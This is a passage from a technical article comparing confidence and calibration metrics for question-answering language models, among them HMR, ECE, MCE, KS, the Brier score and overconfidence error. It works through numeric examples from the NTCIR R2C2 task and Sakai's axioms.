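|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMR | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

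A constant confidence score of 0.5 gives a higher HMR than any other constant, whether the system is right 10% or 90% of the time. For a system with 90% accuracy, a constant score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated but gives an HMR of only 0.18, so HMR may not reward honest reports.

In Sakai's illustration of the harmonic mean, rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, while rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.50. The first system's average confidence was 0.1 on both wrong and right answers, and the second's was 0.5 on both. Since neither system's average confidence differs between right and wrong answers, the gap between the two harmonic means reflects only how high the confidence scores are.

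An HMR of 0.50 is still a useful baseline. Scores unrelated to correctness have about the same mean for right and wrong answers, so they should exceed 0.50 only by luck. However, a system that scores below 0.50 may still separate its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent.

### When one group is small or empty

A single answer can move HMR from its lowest possible value, 0, to its highest, 1. If a system gets 99 out of 100 questions right and reports a confidence of 1 every time, R_U is 1, but R_O is 0 because the one wrong answer has full confidence, so HMR is 0. If the system had got that question right too, R_O would have been 1 by convention, and so would HMR.

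The zero is partly justified, because the system gave no warning of its one mistake and modesty evaluation tests for such warnings. But a system that gets 99 questions wrong and one right, with full confidence throughout, also has an HMR of 0, even though its answers are far less trustworthy than the first system's.

At the opposite extreme, *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* describes a system that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence. Its perfect HMR depends on the convention that sets R_U to 1, and it is just as fragile. One right answer with zero confidence would reduce both R_U and HMR to 0. The convention also raises the HMR of less extreme systems. A system that reports 0.5 on every answer has an HMR of 0.67 if all its answers are wrong, but 0.50 if one of them is right.

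The BITEM team suggests adding questions that the document collection cannot answer, to keep R_O meaningful for very accurate systems. Otherwise, a system could get an R_O of 1 simply by having no wrong answers.

Even when neither group is empty, HMR can depend heavily on a few wrong answers. BITEM's most accurate official run in R2C2 got 59 of 64 questions right and had an HMR of 0.49. One of its five errors was on a question about the food associated with Hannibal Lecter. The reference answer was "Liver with Chianti", and the system answered "fava beans" with a confidence of 100. If the grader had accepted that answer, accuracy would have risen by less than two percentage points, but R_O would have risen from 0.35 to 0.43 and HMR from 0.49 to 0.57.

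The same imbalance makes HMR easy to raise with crude scores. Another BITEM run got 58 questions right and had an HMR of 0.27. After the task, the team replaced its confidence scores with 100 if the model's longest stretch of reasoning on a question was shorter than the median, and 0 otherwise. This raised HMR to 0.66. The published rewards imply that the rule gave zero confidence to five of the six wrong answers, but also to 26 of the 58 right ones. A program that acted on these scores would discard nearly half of the right answers to avoid five mistakes. HMR still rose because the six wrong answers together count as much as the 58 right ones. The result may also overstate how well the rule works, since the team designed it on the same 64 questions.

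### What to print beside HMR

An evaluator should report accuracy, R_O and R_U alongside HMR. Without accuracy, a reader cannot distinguish an accurate, modest system from one that is usually wrong but assigns low confidence to its wrong answers. This problem occurs in R2C2, where twelve runs had a higher HMR than BITEM's most accurate official run. That run was right 92% of the time, while six of the twelve were right less than 70% of the time.

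The separate rewards show what needs fixing. An R_O of 0.9 with an R_U of 0.1 gives the same HMR as the reverse, but the first system needs more confidence in its right answers and the second needs less in its wrong ones. Together with accuracy, the rewards also let a reader recover mean confidence:

mean confidence = accuracy × R_U + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − R_O).

For X, this is 0.778 × 0.629 + 0.222 × 0.500 = 0.60, which the reader can compare with X's accuracy. Giving the number of wrong answers also helps, because an R_O based on five answers is much less reliable than one based on 500.

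The organisers of R2C2 measure accuracy separately from HMR. The BITEM team would multiply the two into a single score, accHMR. A system that gets everything wrong would then score 0, which is an improvement, but reporting the two separately is safer. An accuracy of 0.9 with an HMR of 0.5 gives the same accHMR as an accuracy of 0.5 with an HMR of 0.9. The product also does little to penalise constant confidence scores. BITEM's most accurate official run had an accHMR of 0.453, and it would have scored 0.461 with the same answers and a confidence of 50 on every one.

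### HMR as a measure of discrimination

Adding the two rewards and subtracting 1 gives

R_O + R_U − 1 = (mean confidence on right answers) − (mean confidence on wrong answers).

Brown used this gap to measure discrimination in the icing forecasts. It is 1 for perfect scores, 0 when mean confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, and negative when the system is more confident in its wrong answers. For X it is 0.129.

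HMR depends on this gap and on one other quantity. Let *D* be the gap and *M* the midpoint between the two means. A little algebra turns Sakai's formula into

HMR = (1 + *D*)/2 − 2(*M* − 0.5)² / (1 + *D*).

The first term rises with discrimination. The second is a penalty that grows as the midpoint moves away from 0.5 in either direction. For X, the first term is 0.564 and the penalty is 0.007, so discrimination accounts for almost all of its HMR.

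The penalty matters most when discrimination is poor. The table shows the range of HMR that is possible for a given gap.

| Gap between the two means | Lowest possible HMR | Highest possible HMR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

HMR mainly measures discrimination when the gap is 0.5 or more. When the gap is near zero, HMR mostly reflects whether the scores lie around 0.5. BITEM's three official runs are in the lower part of this range.

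| BITEM run | R_O | R_U | Gap | HMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.16 | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| Most confident | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Summed agreement | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The single-pass scores were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.463, slightly worse than chance. This is clear from their negative gap but not obvious from their HMR of 0.27. The other two runs rank differently by gap and by HMR. "Summed agreement" has the larger gap but the lower HMR, because its confidence was high nearly everywhere. A constant confidence of 0.5 would have given all three runs a higher HMR.

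### The same difference in statistics

Statisticians and psychologists were using this gap long before HMR. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, shows that it is the slope of the line obtained by regressing forecasts on outcomes, with outcomes coded as 0 or 1. Yates then uses it to break down the Brier score. If *a* is accuracy and *D* is the gap, the result for confidence scores is

Brier score = *a*(1 − *a*) + (variance of the scores) + (mean confidence − *a*)² − 2*D* × *a*(1 − *a*).

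For X, this is 0.1728 + 0.0267 + 0.0316 − 0.0444 = 0.1867. The last term is twice the covariance between scores and outcomes, and it is the only one that can lower the Brier score. Yates calls this covariance "the heart of forecasting skill". In *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, Vieira (2026) regroups the terms into three penalties that cannot be negative. All three are zero only if the forecasts have the same mean and variance as the outcomes and correlate perfectly with them.

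Yates's formula multiplies the gap by *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy but about 0.01 at 99%. The Brier score therefore gives discrimination little weight when a system is nearly always right. HMR has no such factor, so one confident mistake in 100 answers can reduce it to zero while barely affecting the Brier score.

People can find it hard to produce a large gap. Yates asked 38 students and academics for the probability that the home team would win each of 20 college basketball games. On average, their forecasts were only 0.074 higher for games the home team won than for games it lost. Seven people had a negative gap, and the person with the best Brier score had a gap of only 0.28. The forecasters were amateurs, and the games included obscure teams.

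Yates also thought that researchers paid too much attention to calibration. He described two market analysts who only ever forecast a 20% or 70% chance that a price will rise. Analyst A is perfectly calibrated. When Analyst B says 20%, the price always rises, and when B says 70%, it never does. Yates would hire B, whose forecasts identify every rise once the investor learns to reverse them. A has the higher HMR, however. If we treat a rise as a right answer and A makes both forecasts equally often, A's HMR is 0.62 and B's is 0.24. HMR measures discrimination only in the expected direction, which is sensible for users who take a confidence score at face value.

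In regression analysis, the gap is called the coefficient of discrimination and is computed from predicted probabilities instead of confidence scores. Statistical Horizons, a company that teaches statistics, recommends it as a measure of how well a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, and credits it to a 2009 paper by Tjur, who gave it that name. Tjur showed that the gap equals the average of two versions of R², the usual measure of how much of the variation a regression explains.

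In Tjur's setting, fitting an ordinary logistic regression with an intercept makes the average predicted probability match the frequency of the event in the data used for fitting. A language model's average confidence need not match its accuracy, and the gap between its mean confidence on correct answers and on incorrect answers would not reveal a mismatch, because adding 0.1 to every score leaves that gap unchanged. HMR is sensitive to such a shift, but it depends on how far the midpoint of those two means is from 0.5, not from the system's accuracy.

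As a result, HMR can be higher for the less accurate of two systems that are equally good at judging their own answers. Suppose both are perfectly calibrated and have a gap of 0.3 between their mean confidence on right answers and on wrong ones. If one is right 60% of the time, its means must be 0.72 and 0.42, which gives an HMR of 0.64. If the other is right 90% of the time, its means are 0.93 and 0.63, and its HMR is 0.53.

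## Why a calibration error can improve when the confidence scores get worse

Calibration errors avoid the problem in the last example. They compare confidence with accuracy, so both of those perfectly calibrated systems would get an error of zero, even though one was right 60% of the time and the other 90%. Sakai rejected calibration errors because they can go down when someone raises the confidence of a wrong answer or lowers that of a right one.

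### Expected and maximum calibration error

If only one answer in a test has a confidence score of 0.73, its result says almost nothing about whether 0.73 was accurate. Evaluators therefore sort the answers by confidence and divide them into groups called bins. If bin *b* holds *n_b* of the *N* answers, and those answers have mean confidence *c_b* and accuracy *a_b*, then

ECE = the sum over all bins of (*n_b* / *N*) × |*c_b* − *a_b*|.

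The Maximum Calibration Error (MCE) is the largest |*c_b* − *a_b*| across all bins. Lower is better for both ECE and MCE. Researchers usually trace both to *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015). In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use ECE as their main measure and suggest MCE for high-risk applications, where the worst gap matters more than the average one.

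Bins can have equal width, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, or equal mass, which means that each holds the same number of answers. Sakai uses three equal-mass bins for the nine-question example from the previous section. For system X, they look like this:

| Bin | Confidence scores | Right answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 2 of 3 | 0.400 | 0.667 | 0.267 |
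| 2 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 3 of 3 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.200 |

Each bin holds a third of the answers, so ECE = (0.267 + 0.067 + 0.200) / 3 = 0.178. MCE is 0.267.

### Sakai's three axioms

Sakai sets three axioms that a measure of modesty must satisfy when the answers stay the same and only the confidence scores change.

- Lowering the confidence of a right answer must not improve the result.
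- Raising the confidence of a wrong answer must not improve the result.
- Doing both must make the result worse.

The first two axioms allow a measure to stay unchanged. HMR relies on this allowance because it can remain at zero. HMR satisfies all three axioms, while ECE and MCE satisfy none. A single counterexample shows that a measure violates an axiom, but not how often it does so.

### Raising confidence in a wrong answer

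System Z differs from X only on question 3, which both get wrong. X's confidence was 0.4 and Z's is 0.6. The answer stays in the first bin, where the mean confidence is now

(0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.467.

The accuracy of that bin is still 0.667, so its gap shrinks from 0.267 to 0.200. Z's higher confidence in a mistake therefore lowers ECE from 0.178 for X to (0.200 + 0.067 + 0.200) / 3 = 0.156, and MCE from 0.267 to 0.200.

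This happens because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within each bin, just as they do when an evaluator compares average confidence with accuracy over a whole test. Let *O_b* be the total confidence on wrong answers in a bin and *U_b* the total shortfall on right ones. The same subtraction as before gives

ECE = (the sum over all bins of |*O_b* − *U_b*|) / *N*.

In X's first bin, *O_b* is 0.4 and *U_b* is 1.2, a difference of 0.8. In Z's first bin, *U_b* is the same but *O_b* is 0.6, so the extra overconfidence offsets more of the underconfidence and the difference falls to 0.6.

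If an answer stays in its bin and the bin's mean confidence does not cross its accuracy, changing the answer's score changes ECE by the size of that change divided by *N*. For Z, this is 0.2 / 9 = 0.022. Whether raising a score increases or decreases ECE depends on whether the bin is overconfident or underconfident on average, not on whether the answer is right. In an underconfident bin, raising a wrong answer's score by 0.2 lowers ECE exactly as much as raising a right answer's score by 0.2.

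### Lowering confidence in a right answer

The opposite case requires an overconfident bin. In Sakai's second example, system X gives a confidence of 0.5 on questions 1 to 3, 0.6 on questions 4 to 6 and 0.7 on questions 7 to 9. It gets questions 1, 4, 6, 7 and 9 right. The first bin, which holds questions 1 to 3, has a mean confidence of 0.500 but an accuracy of 0.333, because only one of its three answers is right.

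System Y lowers its confidence on question 1, a right answer, from 0.5 to 0.4. The first bin's mean falls to 0.467 and its gap from 0.167 to 0.133. The gaps in the other two bins stay at 0.067 and 0.033, so

ECE for X = (0.167 + 0.067 + 0.033) / 3 = 0.089,

ECE for Y = (0.133 + 0.067 + 0.033) / 3 = 0.078.

Z instead raises the confidence on question 3, a wrong answer, from 0.5 to 0.6, and W makes both changes. The table gives the results for both examples, including KS, a calibration measure that does not use bins.

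| Example | Measure | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HMR (higher is better) | 0.557 | 0.551 | 0.489 | 0.485 |
| 1 | ECE | 0.178 | 0.189 | 0.156 | 0.167 |
| 1 | MCE | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.200 | 0.233 |
| 1 | KS | 0.178 | 0.189 | 0.156 | 0.167 |
| 2 | HMR (higher is better) | 0.504 | 0.498 | 0.486 | 0.480 |
| 2 | ECE | 0.089 | 0.078 | 0.100 | 0.089 |
| 2 | MCE | 0.167 | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.167 |
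| 2 | KS | 0.078 | 0.067 | 0.089 | 0.078 |

In the second example, W has the same ECE as X because lowering confidence by 0.1 on a right answer and raising it by 0.1 on a wrong one leaves the bin's mean confidence unchanged. In the first example, W has a lower ECE than X, even though both changes made the confidence scores worse.

MCE can also stay the same when a confidence score changes. In the first example, Y is less confident than X in a correct answer in the third bin, which increases that bin's gap from 0.200 to 0.233. MCE stays at 0.267 because the first bin still has the largest gap. The axioms permit this, but it is awkward for a measure meant to detect extreme cases.

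### KS

Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines*, proposed a measure without bins because the result of a binned measure depends on how the evaluator draws them. They based it on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two distributions are the same. To compute KS, an evaluator goes through the answers from the lowest confidence to the highest, keeping a running total of the confidence scores and a running count of the right answers. Then

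KS = the largest difference between the total and the count at any point, ignoring its sign, divided by *N*.

The running difference is again *O* − *U*, but for the answers so far, so overconfidence and underconfidence still cancel. In the first example, X's scores add up to 5.4 and it has seven right answers, so its largest running difference, and therefore its KS, is 1.6 / 9 = 0.178. Z's extra confidence in a wrong answer raises the total to 5.6 and lowers KS to 0.156.

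KS equals ECE for all four systems in this example. Gupta and colleagues show that when confidence is consistently too low or too high, the largest difference comes at the last answer, and KS equals the average gap between confidence and accuracy. This applies to X because its bins are all underconfident.

The KS result in the second example is less robust because it depends on the order of answers with the same score. Sakai adds tied answers one at a time, in question order. If we add all tied answers at once before comparing the totals, KS is 0.056 for X and 0.067 for Y, so it rises when confidence in the right answer falls, as the first axiom requires.

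KS still violates that axiom in other cases. For example, suppose a system gives ten answers, each with a confidence of 0.90, and five are right. If we add tied answers together, KS falls from 0.400 to 0.398 when the system lowers its confidence in one right answer to 0.88. Adding tied answers one at a time can give higher values, but KS still falls. ECE also falls from 0.400 to 0.398 with 10, 15 or 20 equal-width bins.

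A related measure, named after the mathematician Nicolaas Kuiper, is the distance between the highest and lowest points of the running difference. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) argues for measures based on running totals because they have no settings to choose, whereas binned measures have to trade detail against statistical reliability. That is a good reason to use running totals to measure calibration, but they do not solve the problem with the axioms, since the Kuiper measure also falls in the first example, from 0.178 to 0.156, counting the starting point of zero.

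### How the bins affect the result

*Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) criticises ECE for its "extreme dependence on the choice of bins". Sakai's examples show how strong this dependence can be. The table gives ECE before and after each change for different choices of bins.

| Bins | Example 1: more confident in a wrong answer | Example 2: less confident in a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| One bin for everything | 0.178 → 0.156 | 0.044 → 0.033 |
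| Three of equal width | 0.178 → 0.156 | 0.044 → 0.033 |
| Three of equal mass (Sakai) | 0.178 → 0.156 | 0.089 → 0.078 |
| Ten of equal width | 0.178 → 0.244 | 0.089 → 0.211 |
| One bin for each answer | 0.400 → 0.422 | 0.467 → 0.478 |

With ten equal-width bins, ECE rises in both examples, as the axioms require. In the first, the wrong answer moves from the bin containing 0.4 to the one containing 0.6. The two answers left in the 0.4 bin are both right, so that bin now has a gap of 0.6 and contributes more to ECE. The counterexamples therefore do not hold for every version of ECE. With ten bins, ECE fails only in other cases, such as the one with ten answers at 0.90.

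The first row uses a single bin, so the two faults cancel as much as possible and ECE is |*O* − *U*| / *N*. The last row uses one bin for each answer, so nothing cancels and ECE is (*O* + *U*) / *N*. Every other choice of bins gives a value between these two. The version in the last row satisfies all three axioms, but it no longer measures calibration. It would give an error of 0.42 to the perfectly calibrated forecaster who was 70% confident on ten questions and got seven right.

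*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), which covers 82 measures, lists that last version as the mean absolute error and includes another researcher's advice not to report it. Lane notes that evaluators usually choose 10, 15 or 20 bins arbitrarily. One attempt to choose the number from the data, on a task with 5,000 data points, gave 14 bins.

Using more bins reduces cancellation, but each bin then holds fewer answers, so chance has a larger effect. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system has an 80% chance of being right on each answer to which it gives 0.8. If a bin holds ten of these answers, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 0.097 between confidence and accuracy. With 100 answers, the average gap is about 0.032. ECE therefore tends to fall as a test gets longer, even if the system's calibration stays the same, so comparing ECEs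 from tests of different sizes is risky.

Equal-mass bins generally give less biased estimates than equal-width ones, but they can split answers that have the same score. In the first example, four of Z's answers have a confidence of 0.6, and only one of them fits in the first bin. Sakai puts a wrong answer there, which gives an ECE of 0.156, whereas a right one would give 0.333. The counterexample does not depend on this tie, since changing the wrong answer's score to 0.59 breaks the tie and gives almost the same result.

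Ties are common because language models often reuse the same few confidence scores. For example, GPT-5.2 gave many answers a confidence of 95%, and 85% of those answers were right. The average gap for this group is 0.10 if every bin contains the same mix of right and wrong answers, but 0.185 if the sorting happens to put the right answers and the wrong ones in separate bins. Evaluators can avoid the problem by keeping tied answers in the same bin, even if this makes the bins unequal in size.

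Equal-width bins have a different weakness, because a tiny change in confidence can move an answer across a boundary. For example, a test might have two answers, a wrong one with a confidence of 0.79 and a right one with 0.81. With five equal-width bins, the boundary at 0.8 separates them and ECE is 0.49. If the right answer's score drops to 0.80, Guo and colleagues' rule puts both in the same bin, and ECE falls to 0.295. Real tests have far more answers, so each jump in ECE is smaller.

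### The case for calibration errors

A defender of calibration could reply that ECE was supposed to fall for Z. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes calibration as "a population-level property", which can hold even if nobody knows in advance which answers are right.

On this view, X's first bin had an obvious fault. Its three scores of 0.4 add up to 1.2, so a user would expect about one right answer, but two were right. Z's scores add up to 1.4, which is closer to two. The evaluator knows that Z gave the wrong answer a higher score, but ECE is meant to measure how well a bin's average confidence matches its accuracy, and that match improved.

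The reply is stronger if the system cannot tell the three answers apart. It should then give all three the same score, 0.667, to match the results. This change lowers ECE from 0.178 to 0.089, but it also lowers HMR from 0.557 to 0.482, because it raises the wrong answer's confidence and the test has only two wrong answers. If the same pattern held over thousands of questions, a developer who relied on HMR would reject a real correction.

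Lane gives a more general reason for using groups. If a measure scores answers one at a time, a system can get a perfect result only by being fully confident and always right. Binned measures, which score answers in groups, also allow a perfect result for a system that makes mistakes, provided its confidence matches how often it is right.

This defence applies to the average of each group but not to the individual scores within it. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.90, and 85 are right. With ten equal-width bins, its ECE is 0.05. If it lowers its confidence in the 85 right answers to 0.841 and leaves the wrong ones at 0.90, all 100 answers stay in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the mean confidence falls to about 0.85, and ECE falls almost to zero. Yet every wrong answer now has a higher score than every right one, so AUROC has dropped from 0.5 to 0. Twenty bins would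 separate the two groups and give an ECE of 0.27, but an evaluator who saw only the ten-bin result would think the scores were perfect.

Sakai recommends HMR for tasks where the axioms make sense, and does not propose replacing calibration errors everywhere. The axioms make sense when a person or program acts on individual answers, since a confident mistake does harm even if a correct answer given with low confidence offsets it in the average. They are less relevant to someone who uses the scores to estimate a total, such as how many of the next thousand answers will need correcting.

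### The Brier score

Sakai also lists the Brier score among the measures that violate all three axioms, and Sakai and colleagues repeat this claim in their description of R2C2. Whether the claim is true depends on the version of the Brier score.

The version Sakai tests needs a probability for every possible answer to a question. For each answer, we subtract 1 from its probability if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong, and square the result. We then average these squares over all possible answers to all questions.

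The failing case is a third example, with three questions and six options each. X picks the right option on question 3 with a probability of 0.6 and gives the remaining 0.4 to a single wrong option. Y lowers the right option to 0.5 and gives 0.1 to each of the other five. The squared errors on that question add up to

(0.6 − 1)² + 0.4² = 0.32 for X,

(0.5 − 1)² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.30 for Y.

Y loses something by being less confident in the right option, but gains more by no longer putting 0.4 on one wrong option.

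Z makes its change on question 2, which it gets wrong. It raises the probability of its chosen option from 0.4 to 0.5, but also raises that of the right option from 0.3 to 0.4. The sum of the squared errors falls from 0.68 to 0.62. It is hard to call this a flaw in the measure, because Z's probabilities are better in one respect and worse in another. The axioms concern only the confidence in the chosen answer, while this summed version of the Brier score covers all the probabilities. If the other options gain or lose probability in proportion to what they already had, the summed version satisfies the axioms too.

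Systems that answer in free text usually have no fixed list of options. R2C2, for instance, collects one answer and one confidence score per question, so nobody could compute the summed version there. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense define the Brier score for language models with one confidence per answer, which is the version used in the earlier sections. For X in the first example, the seven right answers have squared errors of 0.36 twice, 0.16 twice and 0.04 three times. The two wrong ones have 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 1.68, and

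Brier score for X = 1.68 / 9 = 0.187.

For Z, the squared error on question 3 rises from 0.4² = 0.16 to 0.6² = 0.36. This brings the total to 1.88 and the Brier score to 0.209, so Z scores worse, as the axioms require. The table shows the results for all three examples, where lower is better.

| Example | Version of the Brier score | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One confidence per answer | 0.187 | 0.192 | 0.209 | 0.214 |
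| 1 | Summed over options | 0.130 | 0.133 | 0.135 | 0.138 |
| 2 | One confidence per answer | 0.233 | 0.246 | 0.246 | 0.258 |
| 2 | Summed over options | 0.196 | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.204 |
| 3 | One confidence per answer | 0.160 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.220 |
| 3 | Summed over options | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.112 | 0.111 |

The version with one confidence per answer always satisfies the axioms. A right answer with confidence *p* contributes (1 − *p*)², which grows as *p* falls, and a wrong one contributes *p*², which grows as *p* rises. Changing one score does not affect the other terms, so they cannot offset the increase. This version also always penalises lowering confidence in a right answer or raising it in a wrong one, even when only one of these changes occurs, while HMR sometimes stays the same. It is also a strictly proper scoring rule, unlike HMR.

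The two measures still weigh the same change differently. In the second and third examples, Y and Z have equal Brier scores because each moved one score by 0.1, starting from the same distance to the outcome. HMR ranks Y above Z in the second example (0.498 to 0.486) and Z above Y in the third (0.574 to 0.545). The third example has only one right answer, so that answer's confidence alone determines R_U.

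Sakai also objects that the Brier score reflects wrong answers as well as poor calibration. This objection matters to an evaluator who wants to report accuracy separately, but it is unrelated to the axioms.

Like the Brier score, the soft F1 score in Lane's review is an older measure that satisfies the axioms. It was designed for systems that are nearly always confident and make only a few mistakes, which an ordinary average would hide. It treats 1 minus the confidence score as a warning that the answer is wrong. Like HMR, it is the harmonic mean of two parts. The first is the share of the total warning that falls on wrong answers, and the second is the average warning given to wrong answers, which is the same as R_O. In the first example, soft F1 falls from 0.357 for X to 0.351 for Y, 0.296 for Z and 0.291 for W. The axioms are a reason to prefer HMR to ECE, MCE or KS for judging individual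 answers, but not to soft F1 or the Brier score with one confidence per answer.

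## Telling overconfidence from underconfidence in calibration results

ECE, MCE and KS all discard the sign of the difference between confidence and accuracy, so an ECE of 0.10 can come from an overconfident system or an underconfident one. This is one of Sakai's reasons for proposing HMR. But the sign is easy to keep, and several studies of language models report it.

### Signed gaps

The simplest directional measure is the overall gap used earlier,

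*G* = mean confidence − accuracy.

Mean confidence minus accuracy is positive when a system is overconfident on average and negative when it is underconfident. This measure requires no bins, but overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others, leaving a difference of zero.

Splitting ECE by direction reveals such cases. With the same symbols as before,

over part = the sum of (*n_b* / *N*) × (*c_b* − *a_b*) over the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy,

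under part = the sum of (*n_b* / *N*) × (*a_b* − *c_b*) over the bins where accuracy exceeds confidence.

ECE is the sum of the two parts, and *G* is the overconfidence part minus the underconfidence part. Opposite errors in different bins therefore offset each other in *G* but not in ECE. System X in Sakai's second nine-question example has errors in both directions.

| Bin | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
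|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | +0.167 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.667 | −0.067 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.667 | +0.033 |

Each bin holds a third of the answers, so the over part is 0.0667 and the under part is 0.0222. Their sum is the ECE, 0.0889, and their difference is *G*, 0.0444, which is mean confidence (0.600) minus accuracy (0.556). A reader who has only a published ECE and *G* can calculate the over part as (ECE + *G*)/2 and the under part as (ECE − *G*)/2.

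Errors within a bin still cancel, so the choice of bins changes both parts but not their difference. With one bin per answer, the two parts are *O*/*N* and *U*/*N*.

Random gaps between confidence and accuracy inflate the overconfidence and underconfidence parts of ECE as well as the total, so small values in both parts are weak evidence that a system is overconfident in some cases and underconfident in others.

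The same arithmetic works for groups of questions. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) examines Laya, the small decision model from the earlier comparison of eight scores. Its overall gap was only +0.027, but one group of decisions contributed +0.057, so the other groups must have contributed −0.030 in total. In the group labelled "choice:11+", presumably questions with 11 or more options, 240 of the 270 answers had confidence above 0.8, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 23 percentage points.

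How to recalibrate a model depends on whether it is overconfident or underconfident. Temperature scaling, a common method, corrects overconfidence by raising the temperature, which softens the probabilities, and underconfidence by lowering it, which sharpens them. A single temperature therefore cannot fix groups that err in opposite directions.

### The Overconfidence Error

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, wanted a measure for high-risk uses, where confident mistakes do the most harm. Their Overconfidence Error (OE) is

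OE = the sum over all bins of (*n_b* / *N*) × *c_b* × max(*c_b* − *a_b*, 0).

Overconfidence error is the part of expected calibration error (ECE) that comes from overconfident bins, with each bin also weighted by its mean confidence. A gap of 0.10 counts as 0.095 in a bin with a mean confidence of 0.95, but only 0.03 in a bin at 0.30. Underconfident bins add nothing to the total.

That makes OE unsafe to use alone. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained image classifiers on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. As they increased a setting that controls the blending, OE kept falling. ECE was lowest at moderate values and then rose because the classifiers had become underconfident, so a developer who tracked only OE would have kept increasing the setting.

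OE also violates Sakai's first axiom. In the second example, lowering X's confidence in a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces OE from 0.036 to 0.029, because that answer is in an overconfident bin.

Overconfidence error (OE) is more useful when reported alongside expected calibration error (ECE). In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) took confidence scores from the token probabilities of three models that are now old. They then showed people the models' explanations, without the scores, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

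| Source of the confidence score | ECE | OE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.064 |
| People reading GPT-3.5's explanations | 0.264 | 0.220 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.098 |
| People reading PaLM2's explanations | 0.291 | 0.229 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.008 |
| People reading GPT-4o's explanations | 0.165 | 0.084 |

PaLM2 and GPT-4o have similar expected calibration errors (ECE), but PaLM2's overconfidence error (OE) is 12 times as high. GPT-4o was almost certainly underconfident, because it got 63% of the questions right with a mean confidence of roughly 0.5. That mean follows from how the researchers chose the questions, which was to spread GPT-4o's confidence scores evenly from 0 to 1. People who read GPT-4o's explanations were still noticeably overconfident. When the wording of the explanations matched the model's confidence, the readers' OE fell from 0.084 to 0.008 and their ECE from 0.165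 to 0.111.

### Two diagnoses of system X

All three bins of system X in Sakai's first example are underconfident, so the over part of ECE is zero and *G* is −0.178. Yet Sakai calls X more overconfident than underconfident because its R_O is lower than its R_U, and adds that the other measures cannot show this.

Both statements are correct, but they compare X with different standards. R_O is lower than R_U whenever the midpoint between mean confidence on right answers and mean confidence on wrong ones is above 0.5. Accuracy does not enter into it. If *a* is accuracy and *D* is the difference between those two means, a little algebra gives

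R_U − R_O = (2*a* − 1)(1 − *D*) + 2*G*.

For X, the first term is 0.484 and the second is −0.356, which leaves 0.129. X's high accuracy shifts the comparison towards "overconfident" by more than its low confidence shifts it the other way.

When a system is perfectly calibrated, *G* is zero and only the first term remains. Such a system will look more overconfident than underconfident if it is right more than half the time, and more underconfident than overconfident if it is right less than half the time, unless its scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. For the calibrated system with 90% accuracy in the earlier comparison, R_U exceeds R_O by 0.56.

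The two diagnoses call for opposite adjustments. Adding 0.178 to each of X's scores would close the overall gap, while subtracting 0.064 would make the rewards equal.

| Change to every score | *G* | ECE | R_O | R_U | HMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.064 | −0.242 | 0.242 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| None | −0.178 | 0.178 | 0.500 | 0.629 | 0.557 |
| Add 0.178 | 0 | 0.074 | 0.322 | 0.806 | 0.460 |

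X's scores should be increased if people will read them as probabilities. A developer can use the comparison of rewards to work out how to shift the scores to raise HMR, but that is a different goal. The evidence for underconfidence is weak because there are only nine answers. Even if X's scores were exactly right, X would get seven or more answers correct about 22% of the time.

### Why the direction depends on the sorting

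Of the two bodies of psychological research mentioned earlier, one also grouped its data by objective probability and generally found underconfidence, while the other, calibration research, grouped its data by stated probability and generally found overconfidence. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. They then reproduced the pattern with a model in which the number people report is their true judgment altered by random error.

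Suppose, for example, that equal numbers of events have true probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A forecaster knows these values, but each report is equally likely to be 0.2 too low, correct or 0.2 too high. An error that would take a report below 0.1 or above 0.9 leaves it unchanged.

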